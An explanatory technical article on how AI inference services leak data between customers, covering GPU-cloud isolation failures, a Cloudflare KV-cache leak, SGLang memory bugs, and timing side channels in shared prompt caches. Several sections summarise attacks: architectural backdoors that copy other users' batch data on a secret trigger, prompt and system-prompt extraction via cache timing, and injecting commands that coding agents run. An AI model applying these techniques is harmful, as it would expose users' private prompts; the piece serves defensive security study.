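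SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells subscriptions and consulting and publishes its provider ratings in a paid newsletter. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), which introduced the ratings, states that clients' payments did not influence them. When providers responded slowly, the company also pressured them by telling their current and prospective customers and investors about the flaws.

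The investigation does not name the providers with the worst failures, so customers cannot tell whether their own provider was among them. It also describes individual cases without giving the share of the 25 providers that failed each check, so the "most" in its title is hard to assess. It does name some providers when it compares software versions. Microsoft's Azure, for example, passed the checks on its container software but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and awarded medals to 19, but the medals also reflect price, support and reliability, so they do not show on their own how secure a provider is.

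The most serious case involved Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many servers. Its control plane decides where each container runs. The provider used vCluster, a product that gives each tenant a separate control plane, but let different tenants' containers run on the same servers. From their own tenant account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. They then found that the cluster's software was at least two years out of date, that the rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly, and that anyone on the internet could reach the agent that controls the containers on each server.

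Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible ways to steal credentials and run code in another tenant's environment. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second tenant of their own.

Another tenant on this cluster was a prominent inference provider that sold access to open models directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. Nanos and colleagues write that any tenant of the cluster could have obtained the inference provider's traffic with a trivial attack. The prompts in that traffic came from people who had no contract with the GPU cloud and may never have heard of it. A promise of zero data retention from the inference provider would not have protected them, because an attacker could have read the prompts in transit or in memory.

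An attacker with this access could also have changed the model's responses. Many programmers use AI agents that run commands on their computers, sometimes without asking first. If an attacker inserted a harmful command into a response, such an agent would run it, extending the attack from the data centre to the programmer's computer. The testers demonstrated the takeover only between their own two tenants, and it is unknown whether anyone else had used the same method. The provider took a few months to fix the problem, mostly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

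*For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), a reply from the company that makes vCluster, confirms the findings and says that the provider ignored the company's documentation. The documentation recommends "Private Nodes", or separate servers for each tenant, whenever tenants do not trust each other. Shared servers are acceptable only for teams within one company. The reply adds that private servers also need separate networks. The advice to use separate servers is sound, since a separate control plane does not stop an escape from a container on a shared server, though vCluster also sells products that implement it.

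Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, and the cluster's software was more than two years old by mid-2026, so the provider may well have built its service before the recommended option existed. The reply does not mention this possible excuse, though it would not explain why the provider failed to update anything afterwards.

At another provider, the weak point was monitoring. Customers viewed charts of their clusters in Grafana, a dashboard program that fetched measurements from a shared database. The testers' first dashboard showed another customer's machine by mistake. The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that their dashboard connected to the database with a key that could read every tenant's data. They used the key and found measurements from banks, telecommunications companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

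The exposed data included project names, GPU and storage use, the number of inference requests and the time to first token. Nanos and colleagues do not list prompts or outputs, but such records, like the service logs described earlier, still reveal a good deal about a customer's activity. The provider should have restricted the key itself to one tenant's data, so that a mistake in the display could not reveal anyone else's.

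### Partition keys and network cards

GPU servers exchange data over a fast internal network, often InfiniBand. With disaggregated serving, this traffic can include the KV cache of a customer's prompt. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys, which are numbers that identify the partitions a device belongs to. Two devices can communicate only if they share a partition. A default partition can include every device, so a provider that creates private partitions must also remove tenants from the default one.

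One provider had created a private partition for the testers but left the default partition active. It had also not properly set the key that protects the network's directory. A standard diagnostic command returned 532 host names and network endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The testers told the provider to remove the default partition's key and change the directory key. They did not try to read any traffic, so the result shows that tenants were visible to each other, but not whether their data was exposed.

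This case probably predates the 2026 tests. The test took place in November 2025. Nanos and colleagues say that after they first published the finding, a provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword it, and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding.

On another cluster, a provider had placed the testers' four servers in both a private partition and the default one. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but a basic connection test between their own four servers failed. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing the setup. It also used a single administrative key for every server, so anyone who stole that key would have had full access to all of them.

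Many providers use the network card to separate tenants on the ordinary network. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer, with its own processor, memory and operating system, that can run each tenant's firewall and virtual network. This takes work off the server and should put the rules out of the customer's reach. However, the cards' default mode trusts the server's administrator, who on a bare-metal server is the customer. In this mode, a private link connects the server to the card's computer, and a customer who gets in through it may be able to change the firewall meant to contain them.

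NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the link, but the link stays open unless the provider changes the default setting. The testers checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server with the link open. That sample is too small to estimate how common the mistake is.

### What remains when a machine changes hands

A tenant can also leave data behind for the next tenant. *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers* (Cloudflare, September 24, 2026) is about a service that runs customers' programs on shared servers. Cloudflare also uses the service for sandboxes in which AI agents can run code, but it is not an inference service.

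The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) attributes the flaw to how Cloudflare's servers allocated disk space. The servers gave each container 64-kilobyte blocks from a common pool as it needed them, rather than reserving a fixed area of disk, and took the blocks back when the customer deleted the container. Linux normally wipes a block before giving it to a new owner, but Cloudflare's configuration skipped that step. If a new container wrote 4 kilobytes to a reused block, the new customer could read the previous customer's data in the other 60.

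Oren Yomtov of the security company Accomplish reported the flaw on September 4. His team found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of the 22 physical machines they reached, across four continents. The data included databases, browser profiles and files of a type that typically holds passwords. The researchers say their scripts checked only the format and quantity of the data and did not display its contents. An attacker could not choose a victim, because Cloudflare decides which server each container runs on, but could have collected a lot of data through repeated attempts.

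Switching the wiping back on protected only blocks that the servers handed out from then on. Old data remained in blocks that running containers already held and in stored copies of software that new containers could inherit. Cloudflare therefore also replaced the disk of every running container and cleared those copies, finishing on September 19. It searched its records and found no sign that anyone else had used this method. The Hacker News points out that Cloudflare did not say how far back the records went or when it had introduced the unsafe setting, so the length of the exposure is unknown.

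The same mistake would be serious on an inference server that moves its KV cache to disk. A provider can guard against it by encrypting each customer's disk with a separate key and destroying the key when the customer leaves. Any block that was not wiped is then unreadable.

Wiping a server's disks does not undo changes to firmware, the software stored on the devices themselves. A provider usually prepares a bare-metal server for its next customer by reinstalling the operating system, which replaces the contents of the disk but not the software on the network card. If the server has a BlueField network card that trusts it, the first customer can install a new operating system on the card. Any changes remain after the provider reinstalls the server, and the next customer's traffic then passes through the modified card.

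Nanos and colleagues describe this as a consequence of the design and report no case of it happening. Other evidence suggests that attacks below the operating system could harm AI services. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the security company Eclypsium describes a demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has an interest in publicising the danger. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers renting out bare metal close the link between server and card, and rewrite the card's operating system and firmware each time a server changes customers.

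## Requests mixed up inside the serving engine

Customers can receive each other's data even when a provider gives a model its own clean servers, assigns the GPUs to nobody else and locks down the network, because only the serving engine's code keeps track of which part of the KV cache belongs to which customer. An ordinary bug in that code can therefore mix up customers' data. An intruder who takes over the engine's server may also be able to watch every request on it, as NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges after a break-in through a flaw in SGLang.

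### The GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare

Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 responses from Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running open-weight models, contained data from other customers' requests, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). The responses came from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. In its October 26 report, Cloudflare attributed the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in the SGLang serving engine.

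The mismatch was between GLM-5.3's context window, the longest text the model can handle at once, and the KV cache on Cloudflare's prefill machines. Cloudflare, which uses disaggregated serving for this model, offers it with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, about 65% of the window. Memory is scarce with models of this size. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a post from the same August, describes compressing both the KV cache and the weights to make such models fit.

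A cache smaller than the context window is safe as long as the engine rejects prompts that do not fit in the cache. As Cornelißen explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), Cloudflare knew about this size difference before launch and assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang did reject them, but they continued through the system anyway.

Take a prompt of 700,000 tokens. If each page, or block, of the cache held 64 tokens (a figure chosen only for illustration), the prompt would need 10,938 pages. The request would then go wrong as follows:

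1. The decode machine reserves 10,938 pages for the KV cache it expects to receive.
2. The prefill machine finds that the prompt does not fit. SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a placeholder one token long.
3. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, but not at whether SGLang has rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill machine processes the placeholder and writes a single page.
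5. The decode machine reads all 10,938 pages. The other 10,937 still hold keys and values from earlier requests.

SGLang does not wipe KV cache pages between requests. Cornelißen says inference engines usually skip this step for speed. During decode, the model accesses the prompt only through the KV cache, so it responded as if the leftover data were part of the customer's text. The customer received a fluent reply with a success status code.

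A cache salt would not have helped, because the decode machine had reserved these pages rather than finding them by prefix lookup. Wiping each page before reuse would have produced a nonsensical answer instead of a leak, and the extra work looks modest. A conventional model rereads a request's whole cache for every output token, so for a reply of 410 tokens, the average in the year-long trace described earlier, one additional write per page would add well under 1% to that memory traffic. The proportion would be higher for models that read only part of the cache for each token, and the actual slowdown would depend on how the engine scheduled the wiping around other work.

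### Why testing missed it

Before launch, Cloudflare tested the status codes, streaming and speed of the responses, but not whether the answers were correct. A leaked response would pass all of those tests. It may have been unusually fast, since the prefill machine had processed one token instead of some 700,000, but a test that checks only for slow responses would not flag that.

A tester could have exposed the problem by putting a fact into a 700,000-token prompt and asking the model to repeat it. On a machine with no other customers, though, the leftover pages would contain the tester's own earlier prompts or nothing meaningful, so the tester would see a broken answer and might not suspect a leak. Similarly, on July 6, seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model, another SGLang user publicly reported the same bug as one that made the engine generate garbage. That description is fair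 enough for a company that runs the engine only for itself, but it omits that the garbage on a shared service is other people's data.

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC. It restored access at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and Cloudflare compares the cache size with the context window before each deployment. The patched engine rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines.

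Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately, and considers the affected requests consistent with normal use of long prompts. That consistency is weak evidence, because someone trying to get other customers' data would also have sent long prompts. Each attempt would have cost about 95 cents at Cloudflare's listed price of $1.40 per million input tokens, though the attacker could not have chosen a victim. A better reason to doubt that anyone harvested data systematically is that the bug affected an average of about 11 responses a day across the whole service.

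On the day of the repair, Cloudflare's public status page listed the incident as "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, on the same day as a post from the SGLang team. Cloudflare did not say in that account whether it had informed the affected customers.

Vague status messages also make other suspected cases hard to judge. cside, a web security company, describes reports from June 2026 that users of Anthropic's API received what looked like other customers' output during an incident Anthropic labelled "elevated errors". Anthropic has not confirmed that any data passed between users. Models sometimes produce unrelated text without any fault in the engine, so a strange reply is weak evidence of a leak by itself. The operator could compare the reply with its records of what other customers sent,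 but under zero data retention it may have none.

### Late writes into reused memory

Cloudflare's leak happened because expected data never arrived. SGLang also had a problem with data arriving after its destination had been reassigned. The SGLang team described this wider class of flaws in its October 26 post, *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*, which Cornelißen summarises.

Suppose a lawyer uploads a long contract to a chat service and closes the browser tab while the prefill machine is still sending the KV cache to the decode machine. The decode machine ends the request and reassigns that request's memory pages to another customer's request. Because the prefill machine is still sending, part of the contract's KV cache is written to the second customer's pages, and that customer's answer may then draw on the contract.

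A "use-after-free" occurs when a program uses memory that it has already given back. The SGLang team calls its version "distributed" because one machine gives the memory back while another is still using it. This is hard to notice because the machines transfer the cache by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory. The engine on the receiving machine does not handle each piece of data as it arrives, so it has no natural point at which to reject late data. The sound approach is to keep the pages out of use until the sender confirms that it has stopped writing.

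Cancelled requests, which are common, can trigger late writes, whereas the Cloudflare leak required an enormous prompt and an undersized cache. Wiping pages before reuse would not help, because the stray data arrives after the wipe. The flaws affected default configurations of SGLang from the 0.4 versions of early 2025 onwards, if the operator ran prefill and decode on separate servers and used Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer the cache. A single server that did not use this transfer path was safe. Cornelißen mentions no case in which a late write exposed a customer's data, but a short fragment of somebody else's text in an odd answer would be easy to overlook.

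If a late write corrupted a KV cache page and the engine stored that page as a reusable prefix, later requests could also pick up the wrong data. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes a setup in which all the machines in a cluster share one KV cache so that prefill machines can reuse each other's work. In such a setup, the corrupted page could affect requests on other machines.

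The SGLang team released the fixes in stages. By default, version 0.5.21 protects operators who use Mooncake or NIXL. Those who use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on October 19, which is the minimum Cloudflare recommends. The team left some corrections for 0.5.23. It did not add the fixes to older branches, but operators who must stay on 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 can reduce the risk with temporary settings.

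SGLang also offers a checksum, a short number calculated from the transferred data. The decode machine calculates its own checksum from the data it received and compares the two. This would catch pages that were missing or altered at the time of the comparison, but presumably not a stray write that arrived afterwards. The checksum is off by default because it takes extra computation, and it does not yet cover every model architecture. An operator that serves unrelated customers has good reason to turn it on where it is available.

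### What SGLang 1.0 refuses

Before SGLang 1.0, released on December 4, 2026, the engine adjusted or ignored some settings it could not honour and continued with a warning. *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind the project, states that the engine now refuses to start or rejects the request in the cases this release addresses. The team will now treat any silent change to an operator's explicit setting as a bug.

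Version 1.0 might still start with Cloudflare's original configuration. LMSYS illustrates the new behaviour with a setting for speculative decoding, a way of speeding up output, rather than with the cache size. There is also a case for letting a server start when its cache is smaller than its context window, because it can still answer shorter prompts. Protection then depends on the engine properly rejecting each overlong prompt, which the October fixes address. Cornelißen advises operators to check the cache size in the engine's startup log and lower the context window if the cache is smaller. They need to repeat this check after any change to the model's weights, their compression or how the engine divides the model among GPUs, since each can change how much memory is left for the cache.

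The startup log matters because version 1.0 still changes some settings silently. *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (Park, 2026) lists four unresolved cases and a fifth whose fix was not included in the release. One of these directly affects the cache. When a certain component is used on AMD GPUs with a context window above 8,192 tokens, SGLang takes the share of GPU memory that the operator set aside for the model and its cache and multiplies it by 0.85. On a 192-gigabyte GPU, an operator who reserves 90% expects about 173 gigabytes and gets 147. If the model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, the space left for the cache shrinks by more than a third, from 73 gigabytes to 47, and a cache sized to match the context window no longer does.

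Version 1.0 also fixes a bug in speculative decoding, in which the engine quickly drafts several tokens ahead and then has the main model check them. According to Local Model Watch's *SGLang v1.0.0公開* (2026), when a request was close to the limit of its context window, this process could write into memory that belonged to other requests. The drafted tokens probably ran past the end of the space reserved for the request. Like the two problems above, this bug is in the bookkeeping that assigns memory to requests.

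### How a batch can affect each answer

The engine runs requests from different tenants through the model together in a batch. Even when the memory is correctly assigned, one customer's answer can depend slightly on the other requests in the batch. In principle the requests do not interact, because the engine represents them as separate rows of a large table of numbers, multiplies every row by the same model weights and gives each request access only to its own KV cache.

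The most common reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. GPU programs split long sums into pieces that they add in parallel, and many choose the split based on the batch size. Higher server load can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, and occasionally the next word the model generates.

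In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the engine set to always choose the most likely next token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the GPU programs so that the order of each sum no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42.

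Rounding of this kind reveals little about other tenants. It depends on the size of the batch, so a co-tenant could learn at most something about how busy the server is. But it makes mix-ups harder to find. If the same prompt always gave the same answer, an operator could rerun a suspicious request and treat any difference as a sign of a fault. With ordinary batching, a harmless rounding difference can also change the answer. LMSYS lists deterministic inference, which removes this variation, among SGLang's features, and operators could use it only for such checks to avoid the overhead on the rest of their traffic.

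Some mixture-of-experts models have had a stronger link between requests in the same batch. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. GLM is a mixture-of-experts model. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. With 32 tokens, eight experts and one expert per token, an even split would be four tokens per expert, and the engine might allow five. If another tenant's tokens fill the five places at an expert, your token has to skip that expert, and your answer may change.

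*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that an attacker could use such limits to alter the answers to other requests in the same batch. A follow-up by Yona and colleagues, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), recovered a victim's whole prompt. The attacker guessed the prompt one token at a time and checked each guess by its effect on the attacker's own output, which took about 100 queries per token on average.

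Both were laboratory demonstrations. The prompt-stealing attack used a model cut down to two layers and a routing method in which experts choose tokens, and it required the attacker's requests to land repeatedly in the same batch as the victim's. On a busy service with continuous batching, an ordinary customer has little control over which requests share a batch. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang also normally process every token, however many go to one expert, so tokens don't compete for places. The work is still relevant to an operator that brings back capacity limits to save time or memory.

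### Models altered to leak within a batch

A model's supplier can also link requests on purpose. Nicolas Küchler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025). They added a few calculations to a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses its weights. The added calculations copied information from one row of the batch to another when a request contained a secret trigger. An attacker who knew the trigger could then read the inputs and outputs of other users in the batch, or dictate the answers they received. Retraining the weights does not reliably remove such a backdoor, because it is in the architecture.

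The attacker has to get the altered architecture onto the provider's servers, which is realistic where a provider runs models that anyone can upload along with their own code. The attack is also relevant to arrangements like Bedrock's deployment accounts, where AWS copies each developer's inference software into an account that the developer cannot enter. Access permissions alone would not stop a malicious developer from becoming an ordinary customer of its own model and reading other customers' prompts in the responses. Nobody has reported such a case, and a large developer would risk its whole business by trying.

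Küchler and colleagues also built a defence that traces how information flows through a model's calculations to prove that no row of the batch can influence another. Operators can run this check before they deploy a model. When the team ran it on models from Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, they found more than 200 that accidentally mixed information between requests.

The cause was dynamic quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding numbers to a small set of evenly spaced values. The spacing depends on the largest number present, and the affected models calculated one spacing for the whole batch. With 127 steps and a largest number of 10, each step is about 0.08, so 0.3 becomes roughly 0.31. If another request in the batch contains the number 100, each step grows to about 0.8, and the same 0.3 becomes 0. This is much less serious than reading someone's prompt, but it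 lets one tenant's input degrade another's answer. Developers can avoid it by calculating the spacing separately for each request.

### The wrong fine-tuned adapter

Many organisations customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train on their own data while leaving the main model unchanged. An engine can serve many adapters on one shared model, even within a single batch. An adapter trained on a company's internal documents can leak their contents if the engine applies it to another customer's request.

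*Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) describes an IBM system that controls access to adapters at the gateway. The gateway identifies the user, checks their role, department and clearance against a policy, and picks a permitted adapter that suits the question. A contractor without access to the engineering adapter gets an answer from the general model. The IBM team writes that unauthorised users cannot reach a restricted adapter "under any circumstances", which is too strong because the gateway only chooses the adapter. The engine still has to apply that adapter to the right row of the batch, and it must not reuse KV cache computed with a different one. To avoid such reuse, vLLM includes the adapter's identity in its cache keys.

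Operators also need to control who can load or replace adapters, since replacing one affects everyone who uses it. Local Model Watch reports that SGLang accepted the ordinary API key for such administrative commands before version 1.0 and now requires a separate administrator key. According to Park, SGLang's new router does not check customers' API keys, so an operator that serves several tenants must put a gateway that checks them in front of it.

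## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Prefix caching can reveal one tenant's prompt to another, even when the serving engine assigns every block of memory to the right request. The cache saves time whenever a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and the customer who sends the later prompt can measure the time saved.

### How an engine recognises a prefix

Comparing each new prompt with every earlier one, word by word, would be too slow, so the engine compares hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, and two different texts practically never produce the same one. The engine splits a prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens each by default in vLLM, and calculates one hash per block. Addagada writes the calculation as follows, with H for the hash function:

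```
h_0 = H(block 0)
h_j = H(h_(j-1), block j)
```

Each hash therefore depends on its own block and on everything before it. Two prompts have the same h_2 only if their first three blocks, or 48 tokens, are identical. The engine looks up h_0, h_1 and so on until one is missing. It then reuses the KV cache for the blocks it found and computes the rest.

The chain is necessary because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", in which the two "do"s have different keys and values. Because of the chain, an early difference between prompts prevents more reuse than a late one. For two prompts of 2,119 tokens, the engine can reuse 124 blocks if they first differ at token 1,990, but none if they first differ at token 5. SGLang instead stores prefixes in a tree and can match them token by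 token.

Addagada writes that vLLM and SGLang look up prefixes by their text alone, so customers of the same engine can reuse each other's caches by default. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM added its optional cache salt after the weakness received a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-46570.

A customer who sends a text for the first time and gets an unusually fast first token can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The difference in speed can be large. When Addagada ran a small model on an Apple computer with a shared prefix of 781 tokens, the first token took 1,861 milliseconds without the cache and 173 with it. Pennas and colleagues found that the gap grows with prefix length and model size, and shrinks on faster GPUs. It almost disappeared for a model with half a billion parameters.

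Most large commercial providers limit cache reuse to one organisation, workspace or project, so a stranger with a separate account cannot make this measurement there. The danger remains for companies that share an engine among customers with its default settings, and for customers of resellers that send everyone's prompts through one account. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports observing such resellers in production.

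### What attackers have recovered

PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference, reconstructs a prompt one token at a time. It relies on the order of replies rather than their speed. The inference engine SGLang offered a scheduling rule that served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. The attacker sends guesses for the next token among filler requests, and the engine answers a correct guess out of turn. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, knowledge of how the engine schedules requests, and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which is usually public.

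The team tested PromptPeek on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, using one A100 GPU and simulated users. Attackers who knew a prompt's template recovered all or part of the user's input with an average success rate of 99%. Recovering the template from a known input succeeded 98% of the time, and attacks with no background knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. An attacker who knew the template needed 60 requests in total to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height. According to Sun and Xiao, current versions of SGLang serve requests in order of arrival by default. This removes the signal that PromptPeek uses, but cached prompts are still processed faster.

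Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used the time to first token, so their attack works under any scheduling rule. Their main target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application puts before each user's text. The attacker first measures a similar system to learn the timing of cache hits and misses, then tests guesses on the real one. The classifier distinguished hits from misses with 99% accuracy and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits. The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. The team assumed a stable network connection for local services and left filtering out internet delays to later research.

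Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which some applications place in front of the model. These caches store finished answers and return one when a new question is similar enough to an old one, so an attacker does not have to guess the exact words. In their tests, one attempt distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy, and five attempts did so with 95.4% accuracy. A cache salt cannot prevent this attack because it does not make two questions less similar. The operator has to keep a separate index of stored answers for each tenant.

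vLLM's 16-token blocks make token-by-token reconstruction much harder, since the attacker sees no hit until a whole block matches. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^83 possible blocks. But Addagada points out that this protects only free text. Many business prompts come from a form, such as "Show transactions for account 12345678 in March", and a customer of the same application knows every word except the number. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and fewer if the attacker knows the branch code. Checking whether someone has recently asked about one particular account takes a single request, whatever the block size. In an earlier attack on such templates, InputSnatch, the researchers extracted the disease from 62% of medical prompts, as Addagada reports.

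### Load from other users

A busy server delays requests for many reasons, which may hide the time saved by a cache hit. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested this in September on a live vLLM server that people were using for other work. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single NVIDIA GB10, a chip for small desktop machines. Abu Bakar added controlled amounts of artificial traffic and compared response times for cached and uncached text.

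Abu Bakar measured the timing signal by dividing the average gap between cached and uncached times by their typical variation. The signal fell from 0.78 with no added load to 0.21 with two programs sending requests continuously, and running four or eight programs caused no further detectable drop. It also fell on a vLLM system spread over two GPUs, from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive because the test machine was already busy with other work.

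A second experiment varied how much of the time the artificial requests overlapped with the attacker's. In the table, 50% means guessing.

| Overlap with added requests | Success with one attempt | Success with nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| About 61% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Almost constant | 58.4% | 69.9% |

Constant load hid the signal less well than intermittent load, perhaps because delays vary less when the server is always busy. The figures for nine attempts come from a formula that treats each attempt as independent, but in practice the attacker's first probe puts the guessed text into the cache. Repeating the probe therefore works best for text that the victim keeps sending, such as a system prompt.

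Success rates from a quiet laboratory server therefore probably overstate how often an attacker who times single requests would succeed against a busy service. But load doesn't make a shared cache safe. Abu Bakar warns against relying on it as a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Two months later, Sun and Xiao found a way to detect cache hits that works under considerable load.

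### A separate cache for each tenant

The most direct defence is a cache salt for each tenant. The engine adds the salt to the first hash, so h_0 = H(salt, block 0). Every later hash includes the one before it, so the salt separates each tenant's whole chain from the others. Addagada's design, KVGov, derives the salt from the tenant's identity and a secret on the server, which stops tenants from working out each other's salts. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request.

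Separate caches slow responses mainly because tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached prompts. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared separate caches for each user with one shared cache. Separation increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. The slowdown depends on how much users' prompts overlap. In the paper's three prompt collections, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%, whereas the traffic study described earlier cites work in which such reuse was rare.

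Suppose 100 tenants use an application whose prompts all begin with the same 3,000-token preamble. The engine computes the preamble once if the tenants share a cache, but 100 times, or 300,000 tokens in all, if each tenant has its own salt. How much this matters depends on how many requests each tenant sends before its cache entry expires. If each sends only one, the separate caches save no work. If each sends 200, an engine with no prefix caching would have to process 60 million preamble tokens, so the separate caches still avoid 99.5% of the work.

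The copies also take up memory. A hundred copies of the preamble would fill about 15% of a cache with room for 2.04 million tokens, the size Cloudflare now uses for GLM-5.3, while one copy would fill about 0.15%.

A salt closes the channel between tenants only if every component uses it. Sun and Xiao cite a case where several engines shared a storage layer whose lookup keys left out the salt, which made cache hits visible across tenants again.

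### Sharing some of the cache

Several research groups have tried to recover the lost reuse by separating only sensitive text. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats every new block as private while a background process checks it for personal information in three stages. Fixed rules catch things like email addresses, a small language model checks cases the rules leave unclear, and a large model handles those still in doubt. Other users can reuse a block only after it passes these checks, and SafeKV makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks like probing. The team reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches.

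Pennas and colleagues, who developed a competing system, rebuilt SafeKV from its description because its code was not public. Their version protected 97% of prompts that contained secrets but missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly" and "I work in the only bakery in the city". The second stage took 2.6 seconds on average when it shared a GPU with the main model, and nobody else could reuse the text until it finished. SafeKV performed much better on a larger server with a spare GPU for the checks. These speed results are imperfect evidence because they come from a competitor's reconstruction, but any system that classifies text will miss some secrets.

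CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses prompts rather than what the prompts mean. It records which user created each block. If Ben sends a prompt with the same first two blocks as an earlier prompt from Ana, the system flags the second block when he reuses it. Ana can still reuse her whole prompt, but when Carla sends a prompt with the same beginning, the engine stops reusing the cache at the flagged block and computes the rest. An attacker trying many values for a name or account number should therefore get at most one informative reply.

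This adds about 0.007 milliseconds to each request. The time to first token stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing on average, and was up to 30% lower than with separate caches. In tests on real prompts, CacheSolidarity protected 96% of the prompts that contained secrets. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect secrets in the first block of a prompt or secrets that the attacker guesses correctly the first time. They recommend full separation for customers who need absolute security.

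*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind PromptPeek, removes the parts of a prompt that a detector marks as sensitive and lets other users reuse the rest, even in the middle of a different prompt. Because keys and values depend on the earlier text, the engine recomputes about a quarter of the tokens in each reused passage to keep the answers accurate. Answer quality fell slightly on two of the three test sets and stayed the same on the third.

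CachePrune cut the time to first token by up to 4.5 times, but in tests that favored it. The baseline engine reused nothing, even within one customer's own requests, because public datasets do not show which user sent which prompt. The researchers also filled the cache with near-copies of the test prompts, which made reuse likely. In the security tests, the attacker could not directly recover any token marked as sensitive, but could use the surrounding text to infer the exact token in 2.2% of cases and a version with the same meaning in 6.4%. Sensitive tokens that the detector misses remain open to direct recovery.

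As a compromise for prompts with a common preamble, KVGov proposes salting the first block that differs between tenants instead of the first block of the prompt. The 100 tenants in the example could then share the 3,000-token preamble, while everything after it stayed separate. For a 2,000-token preamble followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Addagada calculated that figure from measured response times without building the alternative, because vLLM's salt applies only from the start of a prompt.

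Addagada tested KVGov's security only in simulation, where the attacks succeeded every time without a salt and never with one. Those results follow from how the simulation defines a cache hit. The simulation also models PromptPeek as a timing attack, although the original used the order of replies. The argument for salting depends on the hash function, which makes a match between differently salted entries practically impossible. This protection does not cover the shared preamble, where other tenants can still detect that someone is using the application.

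### Why hiding a cache hit does not work

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that a shared cache still leaks timing information when the operator delays answers to cached prompts so that a hit takes as long as a miss. The hit still saves GPU time, so requests waiting behind it finish sooner, and some of those requests may belong to the attacker.

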